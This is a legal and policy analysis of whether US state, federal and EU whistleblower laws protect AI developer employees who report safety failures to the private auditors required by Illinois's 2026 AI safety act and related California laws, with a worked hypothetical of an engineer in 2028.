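# Whistleblower protection for AI employees who report to private auditors

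## Who audits AI developers, and what does whistleblower law do?

A private auditor is a non-governmental body, independent of the AI developer, that checks whether the developer complies with a law, a standard or its own safety commitments. In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require any AI developers to hire one. From 2028, large companies that train the most compute-intensive AI models must pay an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the state's safety rules, including the commitments they have published. California followed in September 2026 with two laws on who may do such work.

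Whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. In the AI laws of 2025 and 2026, those people are mostly government officials and the worker's own managers, and a private auditor is neither. A safety engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised test therefore has some legal protection when telling the state's attorney general or a boss, but may have none when telling the auditor that the company had to hire to find such failures.

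The more auditors rely on what employees tell them, the more this gap matters. How much they rely on employees depends on what kind of auditor the new laws create.

### Auditors, inspectors and evaluators

An auditor collects evidence of what an organisation did, compares it with a statute, a standard or a set of written commitments, and reports where the two differ. For AI developers, the main text is the frontier AI framework, the documented protocols by which a developer says it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack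 or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that senior staff will review the results of dangerous-capability tests before it releases a model. The auditor looks for the results, the minutes of the review and the release date, and checks that they come in the right order, but does not rerun the tests. If the minutes carry the wrong date, the documents will look fine, but the people who attended the meeting will know the date is wrong.

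The developer chooses and pays this auditor, as companies do with the accountants who audit their books. In both cases, the auditor's dependence on the client is a worry.

A government inspector acts on the state's authority and typically has legal powers to enter premises, demand records and question people. A private auditor is a contractor of the developer and has whatever access a statute or contract provides. Funding does not clearly distinguish the two, since Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering its Act. The difference in authority matters for employees because whistleblower laws classically cover reports to the government, which include reports to an inspector, whereas an auditor works under contract to the employer.

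Internal auditors do similar work, but they work for the developer and report to its management or board. A concern that reaches them stays within the company unless someone there decides to disclose it. Whistleblower laws that protect internal reports may well cover a conversation with an internal auditor, so an employee can be safer talking to an internal auditor than to an external one, even though the internal auditor is less independent.

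Model evaluators test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, or whether it deceives the people who monitor it. They need to know very little about how the company operates. The Illinois Act treats evaluation and auditing separately. A developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its public report on each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators took part. The annual audit is a separate duty, set out in its own subsection. Public discussion is less careful about the distinction. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, wrote of mandatory audits "conducted by AI evaluators", and some organisations may end up doing both jobs. An employee could find it hard to tell whether an outsider is acting as an evaluator or an auditor, but the difference matters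 because legal protection depends on the outsider's role.

### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Any whistleblower law has to settle whom it protects, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what remedies they can get if their employer punishes them anyway. An employee who isn't covered on all four points has, in practice, no protection.

Whistleblower laws can protect a wide group (every employee, perhaps contractors and former staff too) or a narrow one. Illinois's AI Act protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who happened to learn the same facts would have to rely on other laws for protection.

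Whistleblower law usually protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a danger to the public, even if they can't prove it. An AI company that breaks a published safety commitment is not necessarily breaking the law, unless a statute requires it to keep that commitment. Illinois requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" their frameworks, so an employee there who reports a broken commitment is reporting a violation of the Act.

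The third part is the recipient list, meaning the people and bodies to whom a worker must make the report for the law to protect it. Legislatures sensibly keep these lists short, because an employee who could tell anyone anything could give trade secrets to a competitor and claim to be whistleblowing. But a worker who reports a real problem to someone not on the list is not protected. The Illinois list includes two state offices, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not include the auditor that another section of the same Act requires the company to hire.

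Laws also differ in the remedies they offer. Under some, a dismissed employee can sue for the job back, lost wages, damages and legal fees. Under others, the employee must rely on a public official to bring a case. Laws also differ on who must prove why the employee was dismissed, which often decides the outcome because employers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing. Besides dismissal, retaliation includes demotion, threats and, in an industry that pays staff heavily in shares, the loss of equity.

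The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main frontier AI law, put developers' transparency duties in the Business and Professions Code and whistleblower protections for employees in a new chapter of the Labor Code. A later legislature might easily amend one without considering the other.

An audit can get three quite different people into trouble with an employer.

In one case, an employee volunteers a concern. For example, an engineer writes to the auditor, unprompted, to report that the safety review took place after the release. This is ordinary whistleblowing, and protection depends mainly on whether the auditor is on the law's list of recipients for protected reports.

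An employee may also reveal a problem by answering an auditor's question. For example, an auditor asks when a review took place, and an engineer gives the true date, which differs from the one in the minutes. The engineer may never have meant to blow the whistle, and management may even have told staff to cooperate. An honest answer is less clearly a "disclosure" than a volunteered report is. Some employment statutes address this doubt with a separate clause for people who assist or take part in an investigation. The person who answers is also easier to identify, because only a few people were in the room.

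The remaining case is the auditor's own employee, such as a junior member of the audit team who thinks the firm is about to approve a bad audit. Here the audit firm is the employer with a motive to retaliate. California has dealt with this in AB 1405, one of its two audit laws of September 2026. The bill digest carried by the news organisation CalMatters describes a ban on a registered auditor preventing or punishing "specified whistleblower activity" by an employee. On the digest's wording, the ban binds the auditor, so a developer that fires an engineer for talking to a registered auditor has not broken it. The gap between audit law and whistleblower law concerns the developer's staff, both those who volunteer information to auditors and those who answer auditors' questions.

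### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and as a significant step beyond both because it requires an audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty in section 10(d) starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

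The audit covers compliance with section 10, which includes the framework and the duty to follow it, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in section 20, so the audit does not cover compliance with either. The auditor will still deal with incidents indirectly, since a framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to them. But the statute does not require the auditor to find out whether the developer punishes employees who speak up.

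The Illinois General Assembly wrote two firm rules on auditor independence. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee, or the size of the fee, depend on the results. The auditor must also show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This requirement makes independence somewhat harder to achieve, because few people have that expertise and most of them have worked for AI developers. The Act does not bar an auditor's staff from negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved and the auditor's procedures for handling such conflicts.

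The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may impose security protocols that restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything, require the auditor to read the materials on the premises, and require confidentiality.

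The enacted text entitles the auditor to materials but not to interviews with employees. It does not require employees to answer an auditor's questions, nor does it bar managers or company lawyers from any conversation that does take place.

The audit rules may imply that auditors will question staff, but this is only a professional expectation and gives the auditor no right to an answer from any particular person. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and generally accepted auditing standards is the name of the American accounting profession's own rulebook, under which auditors routinely question a client's staff. The auditor must also explain any material deviation from the rules "and its rationale", which is hard to learn without asking anybody. A competent auditor will surely want to ask questions, and a developer that refused all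 of them would risk a bad report. But the developer could meet the expectation by offering three well-prepared managers. The permitted security protocols also fit the narrower reading, that auditors have a right to see documents but not to question staff, since most of the protocols govern how documents are viewed.

The audit report has seven required parts. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the rules. The report must list the personnel involved in the audit, include the material on conflicts of interest, describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and bear the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

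Employees could help most with the assessment of internal controls. Colleagues know whether a company's head of safety has the power to stop a release, whereas documents such as an organisation chart may show only that someone holds the post. The methodology section could also be useful, because it should show each year whether auditors are interviewing anyone.

The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. If either office then asks to see the report, it gets access "with redactions", which the developer makes. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply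 with other law. In the published version it must describe and justify its redactions, as far as those same concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

California's legislature had earlier chosen differently. SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required an annual independent audit. According to the summary on the legislative tracker LegiPlex, developers would have had to give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state comes to possess them, but its audit provisions do not provide a way for the state to get them. An employee's concern could therefore reach the auditor and be included in the report, but be redacted in the copy the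 state receives.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties that enforce the audit requirement. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the best-known developers. The list of punishable violations includes failing to have the audit done, but does not separately include withholding materials from the auditor or pressuring staff not to talk.

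### California, Congress and the Assure Act

California's two laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal mostly with the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), they can assess AI systems and models, which makes them sound closer to evaluators than to Illinois's compliance auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also refers to assessing the safety risks of AI systems. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor, AI safety groups as supporters and technology trade associations as opponents.

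California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only auditors on it may carry out a "covered AI audit". Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The duties that an auditor checks therefore come from other statutes. An early analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), similarly described minimum standards for AI auditing "pursuant to any state statutes". California regulates AI auditors in some detail, but the clearest legal requirement for frontier developers to use them is in Illinois.

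AB 1405 goes further than the Illinois Act on independence. According to the CalMatters digest, it bars anyone taking part in an audit from negotiating for or accepting a job with the audited company. It also bars auditors from taking on an audit where a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The agency may investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. These sanctions apply to auditors, so a developer that obstructs an auditor or intimidates its own staff into silence could be penalized only under another law.

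MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills, arguing that national and international AI standards were still developing and that a separate Californian regime for auditing and standards could further fragment the rules.

A proposed federal law, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), could affect the Illinois audit requirement. According to MLex, the bill would preempt, or override, state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. It had not advanced by September 2026. If Congress passed it, its effect on Illinois would depend largely on whether the state's audit requirement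 counted as a new obligation of that kind. A developer may also satisfy the Illinois Act by complying with a federal law that the state agency has designated, but the agency may designate only a law that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois.

California lawmakers introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Assure Act, on 7 December 2026. Besides placing outside auditors in major AI companies, it would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that state officials could halt a model's training in an emergency. A day later, Focal News' *California Lawmakers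 Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described a measure by Senator McNerney under which outside evaluators established by an earlier bill (presumably SB 813) would continuously oversee AI development. This measure may well be the Assure Act, though Focal News does not use that name.

Auditors who work inside the company would have more everyday contact with employees than auditors who visit once a year to review a list of documents. They would sit in on meetings, eat in the canteen and hear unplanned complaints. An engineer should therefore find it much easier to mention that a review happened a week late, but a manager would also find it easier to notice who had been talking to the auditor.

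## Which reports by AI employees does the law protect today?

No American law written for AI whistleblowers lists outside auditors among the people to whom an employee can safely report, and neither does the main federal bill. Illinois comes close to protecting such reports. Its AI Act amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers every industry, to ban retaliation for disclosing a violation of the AI Act. The new clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so on a plain reading it covers a disclosure to an auditor. This considerably improves protection for engineers who work in Illinois, but does much less for engineers in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters and the law protects only reports to listed recipients.

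### The recipient lists

Illinois later borrowed the wording of California's SB 53. Under section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code (full text on FindLaw), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or "another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a breach of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An outside auditor is not among the listed recipients, because the auditor holds no public office, does not direct the employee's work and is not on the developer's staff.

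The list also leaves out some insiders. An engineer's report to a company lawyer or internal auditor with full authority to investigate is protected only if the recipient also has authority over the engineer or is a covered employee. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, finds the term "covered employee" unclear. It could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or it might mean only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also questions whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, one of the government recipients on the list.

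California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills some of these gaps. It protects all employees. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), they can report to public bodies, people with authority over them, and fellow employees with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. An internal auditor would normally qualify, but the list includes no one outside these groups. The section also covers only breaches of the law, not dangers that break no law. That limit matters less than it once did for a skipped safety test, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and LawAI concludes that any employee may report a failure to do so.

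LawAI notes that neither California section covers contractors, although developers often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A contractor who reports a skipped test may therefore have no protection under these sections, even if the report goes to the Attorney General.

Section 1102.5 might help an engineer who speaks to an auditor, because its ban on retaliation also applies when the employer believes that the employee has disclosed information to a listed recipient or may do so. If a company dismisses an engineer after the audit because it fears that the engineer will go to the Attorney General next, the engineer could have a claim without ever having contacted that office, but would have to prove that the company feared this.

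Section 20 of Illinois's AI Act keeps the four categories on California's whistleblower list and adds the state emergency management agency that administers the Act. This addition is sensible. LawAI had found it odd that developers in California send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services while SB 53 leaves that office off the whistleblower list. The Illinois drafters evidently adapted the list to the Act's other provisions, but they did not add the auditor, even though Illinois, unlike California, requires one.

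New York dropped both an audit duty and AI-specific whistleblower protection from its frontier AI law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, describes an original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that required an annual independent audit and protected employees, contractors and corporate officers. By Cooley's account, amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed both provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says instead that an earlier amendment to the bill removed the whistleblower clause. Both accounts agree that the clause was removed, and the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, include nothing on whistleblowers.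 Cooley describes the removed section as covering reports to the developer or the state attorney general, so it would not have protected employees who report to private auditors.

Employees in New York can rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is in some ways more generous than California's general law. Since 2022 it has covered former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as reports of illegality. These reports must go to a public body or a supervisor, and the section defines a supervisor as someone within the employer's organisation, so reports to an outside auditor don't qualify. Section 740 also protects employees who object to an unlawful practice or refuse to take part in it, and it does not specify to whom they must object. An engineer who refused to sign off on a release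 and then told an auditor why could use that clause, at least for the refusal.

In September 2026, New York was soliciting complaints from employees of AI companies that may be skirting state law, according to *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bipartisan bill in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced the House version, H.R.3460, in May 2025, and Senator Chuck Grassley leads the Senate version, S.1792. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, supervisors, or "another individual working for the employer" who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or act on the misconduct. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection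 Act* has the same list. If neither chamber acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills.

The bill would also protect people who assist an investigation by a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Department of Justice or Congress. That clause would not cover an engineer who answers an auditor's questions, because the auditor is a private contractor. The investigation clauses in section 1102.5 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act are also limited to people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation.

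Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers workers, contractors, former staff and, as LawAI notes in criticising SB 53, family members. They may report through the employer's internal channel or to a public authority, and in narrower circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public, they may go public. A company may have an outsider run its internal channel, and the directive's preamble lists auditors among those who could do so. A European employee is therefore using a protected channel when reporting to an auditor in that role, but not when reporting to one who only checks the company's compliance.

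| Law | Status in December 2026 | Protected recipients | Does the list cover an outside auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Act (SB 315), section 20 | Effective 1 January 2027 | State emergency agency, Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15(a) to (c) | In force | Public bodies, government and law enforcement agencies, supervisors, officers, directors, supervisors in contracting organisations | Only if the auditor counts as a supervisor |
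| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15(e) | Effective 1 January 2027 | No list | Probably, for violations of the AI Act |
| California SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1) | In force | As in Illinois section 20, without the emergency agency | No |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | Government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies, people with authority over the employee, employees who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
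| New York RAISE Act | Effective 1 January 2027 | No whistleblower section | No |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | In force | Public bodies, supervisors within the employer's organisation | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, others "working for the employer" with authority to act | Doubtful |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through the AI Act | In force | Internal channel, public authorities, the public in limited cases | Only if the auditor runs the internal channel |

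The audit laws do not add auditors to these lists. The whistleblowing clause in California's AB 1405 binds only auditors. The FRONTIER Act might override Illinois's audit duty but leave in place the state's whistleblower section, which never included auditors. The Assure Act most needs a clause protecting staff who talk to auditors, because its auditors would work inside the company all year.

### Could an auditor count as someone already on a list?

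An employee's lawyer would first argue that the auditor has authority to investigate. An auditor under the Illinois Act has access to unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation from the rules, which resembles authority to investigate and discover. In section 20, however, the phrase applies only to "another covered employee". The Act defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain safety responsibilities and does not specify whose employee, so a lawyer could argue that a member of the audit team qualifies. The rest of the section makes that argument very hard to accept, because the developer must notify every covered employee of their rights, by means such as workplace posters or annual written notices, and that duty makes sense only for the developer's own staff.

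The argument that the law protects reports to auditors is stronger under the federal bill, because "working for the employer" is looser than "employee". The developer hires and pays the auditor, and the bill elsewhere treats independent contractors as people who provide work to an employer. The employee also needs only a reasonable belief that the auditor has authority to investigate. But the argument requires showing that the auditor works for the company being audited, and an independent auditor is supposed to work for the public's benefit as well as the client's. The bill also covers only reports about breaches of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, so it might not protect an employee who reports that the developer skipped a test required only by state law.

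Illinois's general whistleblower law might also protect reports to an auditor, if the auditor counts as a supervisor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, in effect since January 2025, extended the state's Whistleblower Act to disclosures to a supervisor "in an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer". An audit firm has such a relationship with the developer, but the statute defines a supervisor as someone who can direct the employee's work or who has "managerial authority to take corrective action" on the violation. A lead auditor can recommend that a developer run a missing test, and can report that it did not, but cannot order it to. The definition fits staffing agencies better, because their workers have one boss at the agency and another at the client's office.

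The same clause covers a supervisor in a contracting organisation only if that supervisor "makes the employer aware of the disclosure", which would be a problem for audits even if the auditor were a supervisor. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* lists these supervisors as recipients without mentioning the condition, but the statute contains it. On the most natural reading, if an engineer asks the auditor to keep a conversation confidential and the auditor does so, this clause does not protect the engineer, even if the developer later works out who talked.

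### The Illinois clause without a recipient list

Section 90 of the AI Act adds subsection 15(e) to the Whistleblower Act. It forbids employers from punishing a worker who discloses, or threatens to disclose, "in good faith any violation" of the AI Act. The official digest in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the amendment in similar terms. Neither text specifies who must receive the disclosure.

The surrounding text supports reading 15(e)'s omission of recipients as deliberate. Subsections (a), (b) and (c) of the Illinois *Whistleblower Act* each state who must receive the disclosure, and courts commonly presume that a legislature which uses a limiting phrase in one clause and omits it from the next meant to do so. Subsection 15(d), which protects people who disclose violations of the Illinois Bivens Act, a state civil rights statute, has the same form as 15(e) and also lists no recipients.

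A developer could reasonably reply that the legislature cannot have meant to protect an engineer who tells a rival company or a newspaper, so a court should limit the clause to the usual recipients. The good-faith requirement only partly resolves this, since a person can talk to a newspaper in good faith. The developer could also point out that if the clause protected disclosures to anyone, the list in section 20 would add very little for reports of violations. Section 20 would still matter because it also protects reports of dangers that break no law, bans certain gagging contracts and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel.

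The final subsection of section 20 supports the broader reading. It preserves the Whistleblower Act, including the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations, so the legislature evidently expected the general law to go further than the AI-specific one. On the text alone, an engineer who tells the auditor about a violation has the stronger argument. But courts have had no chance to interpret 15(e), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an engineer deciding whether to speak cannot be sure of protection.

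If the broad reading is right, a confidentiality agreement that barred a covered employee from reporting violations to the auditor would be illegal, because section 20(b) bans contracts that stop covered employees from making any disclosure the Whistleblower Act protects. Contractors would often be protected too, because the Whistleblower Act excludes a worker only if that worker is free from the company's control, has an independent business, and works either outside the company's usual line of business or away from all its premises. A red-teamer who works on the developer's own models at a desk in its office may well count as an employee. Section 15(e) would also protect a junior auditor whose firm punished them for disclosing the developer's violation, because it applies to any employer with staff in Illinois.

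But 15(e) covers violations of the AI Act, and auditors also ask about other matters, such as whether senior safety staff have real power. If an engineer tells the auditor that the head of safety has never managed to delay a release, that could be the most valuable information in the audit, but it does not obviously disclose a violation. A manager who punished the engineer for saying it could argue that 15(e) does not apply.

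The wording could also cause a dispute over honest mistakes. Subsections (a) to (c) protect an employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer broke the law. Subsection (e) protects disclosing "in good faith any violation", and a developer could argue that this requires an actual violation. On that view, an engineer who honestly reports a missing test would lose protection if another team had in fact run it. A court might well reject this argument because it would discourage the people the clause is meant to protect, but the drafters could have prevented the dispute by reusing the wording of subsections (a) to (c).

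### What staff of listed companies get

Federal securities law gives further protection to employees of publicly traded companies. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years, and Anthropic has been since November 2026. The protection concerns fraud, so it covers a report about a safety problem only when the company has also misled investors or broken a securities rule.

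Congress passed the main provision, section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or violates any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or any federal law on shareholder fraud. If a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model before release, an engineer who knows the company skipped a test may reasonably believe that it is misleading investors.

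Section 806 protects reports to federal agencies, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and any other "person working for the employer" with authority to investigate, discover or terminate misconduct. The federal AI bill adopted this structure, so the same argument about whether an auditor works for the company arises under section 806. Section 806 also protects an employee who causes information "to be provided" to a listed recipient, a phrase the AI bill lacks. Since the auditor's report goes to the developer, an engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test could claim to have caused the information to reach management.

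Courts have read that phrase narrowly. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper argued that press reports might eventually bring the information to Congress or an agency. The federal appeals court that covers California held that section 806 did not protect leaks to the media, and it treated the list of recipients as complete. An auditor with a legal duty to report to the company would pass the information on much more directly than a newspaper. The engineer would therefore have a stronger case than the Boeing employees, but it would still be a test case.

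Someone who qualifies under section 806 must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within another 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act added another option, which lets a whistleblower go straight to court, allows at least several years to do so, and doubles the back pay.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, sued under Dodd-Frank, saying the company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion held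 that this definition also applies to the law's ban on retaliation. The Court rejected the SEC's broader reading, which covered people who reported only internally, because the statute's definition was clear.

An Anthropic engineer who tells only the safety auditor therefore has no claim under Dodd-Frank, however serious the fraud. Telling the SEC first would make the engineer a whistleblower under the Act. The Court explained that a person who reports both to the SEC and internally can be protected even if the employer retaliates for the internal report. That reasoning extends to a conversation with an auditor only if Sarbanes-Oxley or another securities law independently requires or protects the conversation, so the unsettled question about section 806 matters here too.

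The decision does not bind Illinois courts interpreting Illinois statutes, but it is an example of how judges read rules about who must receive a report. A judge who follows the words strictly will find that section 20 does not protect reports to auditors. The same strict reading helps an engineer who relies on section 15(e), which does not require the report to go to any particular recipient.

### An engineer in Illinois in 2028

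Suppose a large frontier developer has an office in Chicago and has promised in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. In March 2028 the company releases a model without running the test. An engineer on the testing team tells the auditor about this during the first annual audit, and the company fires her two weeks later.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, the Act's whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. An employee who reported the same skipped test in 2027 might therefore not have been reporting a violation of the framework duty. By March 2028 the developer must comply with its framework, so skipping the test violates the Act.

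The engineer is very probably a covered employee, since her job is to assess dangerous capabilities. A colleague who runs the company's release software and noticed that the test results were missing would have a much weaker claim to be covered. The engineer also has reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the Act, because she was there. But section 20 does not protect her report, because the auditor is not on its list of recipients. If she had sent the same account to the Attorney General's workplace rights hotline, which section 20 expressly allows covered employees to use, she would have made a protected disclosure.

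Even then, it is hard to see who would enforce section 20 for her. The civil penalties in section 25(a) apply to a large developer that fails to publish or transmit required documents, makes certain false statements, fails to have an audit, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties do not cover retaliation itself. Under section 25(d), nothing in the Act establishes "a private right of action associated with violations of this Act", so she cannot sue under section 20 herself. A developer whose framework promised not to retaliate would face a penalty for breaking that promise, but the Act does not require a framework to include such a promise.

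This weakness seems to have arisen because Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower section but left out the parts that make it enforceable. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) confirms that covered employees can sue over retaliation under SB 53. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, taking into account the chilling effect on other staff, and that relief continues during an appeal. The fines are small, however, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, compared with a cap of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

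The Illinois engineer would therefore do better to ignore section 20 and sue under section 15(e) of the Whistleblower Act. She need not be a covered employee to use it, and on the plain reading she can use it even though she told an auditor. Section 30 of the Act lets an employee sue over any retaliation that violates section 15. She could ask for her job back, back pay with interest, lost future earnings, legal costs and up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, and the court would have to award her a $10,000 civil penalty as well. The Act provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which gives her lawyer a basis for claiming lost shares too. The Attorney General may also investigate and sue. The developer has a defence if it acted "solely upon grounds other than" her protected disclosure, so a company that dismissed her partly for talking to the auditor and partly for poor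 work should not be able to use it.

The developer's lawyers would probably reply that section 25(d) rules out this suit too, because the AI Act created 15(e) but no private right of action. That argument is weak. Her right to sue comes from section 30 of the Whistleblower Act, which predates the AI Act, and she is suing over the retaliation, not the skipped test. The AI Act's own section 30 also preserves rights and remedies under existing law. If a court still accepted the developer's argument, she would have to hope the Attorney General took up the case, or try the common-law claim that Illinois courts allow when a dismissal violates clear public policy.

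An engineer with this job is much more likely to work in San Francisco than in Illinois. The Illinois audit would still take place, because the duty falls on the company, and the auditor may well interview her. But Illinois courts generally presume that a state statute does not apply to events outside the state, so an employee who works and is dismissed in California could not count on 15(e). California law would govern most of her case, and neither of its lists includes the auditor.

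Her strongest claim in California might rest on a report she made to her manager before the audit. If she had told her manager about the missing test, both Californian sections would protect that report, and she would need to show only that it contributed to her dismissal before the burden of proof moved to the company. If she had gone straight to the auditor, she would have to argue that the company expected her to go to the Attorney General next, or persuade a court that dismissing her for speaking to a legally required auditor violated public policy.

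## Does protection limited to government and management weaken private audits?

The argument that these gaps in the law weaken audits has four premises:

1. Auditors need candid staff, because documents often do not show what a company left undone.
2. Fear of punishment makes staff less candid.
3. Most whistleblower laws leave the auditor off the recipient list.
4. Telling the government instead is not a full substitute for telling the auditor.

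If all four claims are true, auditors will miss some breaches that employees could have pointed out. The evidence for the claims is uneven. There are good reasons to think auditors need to talk to staff, but the many reports of fear inside AI companies are mostly anecdotal. The claim about government is weakest for an employee who already has proof of a serious breach and has decided to report it.

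### What auditors cannot learn from documents

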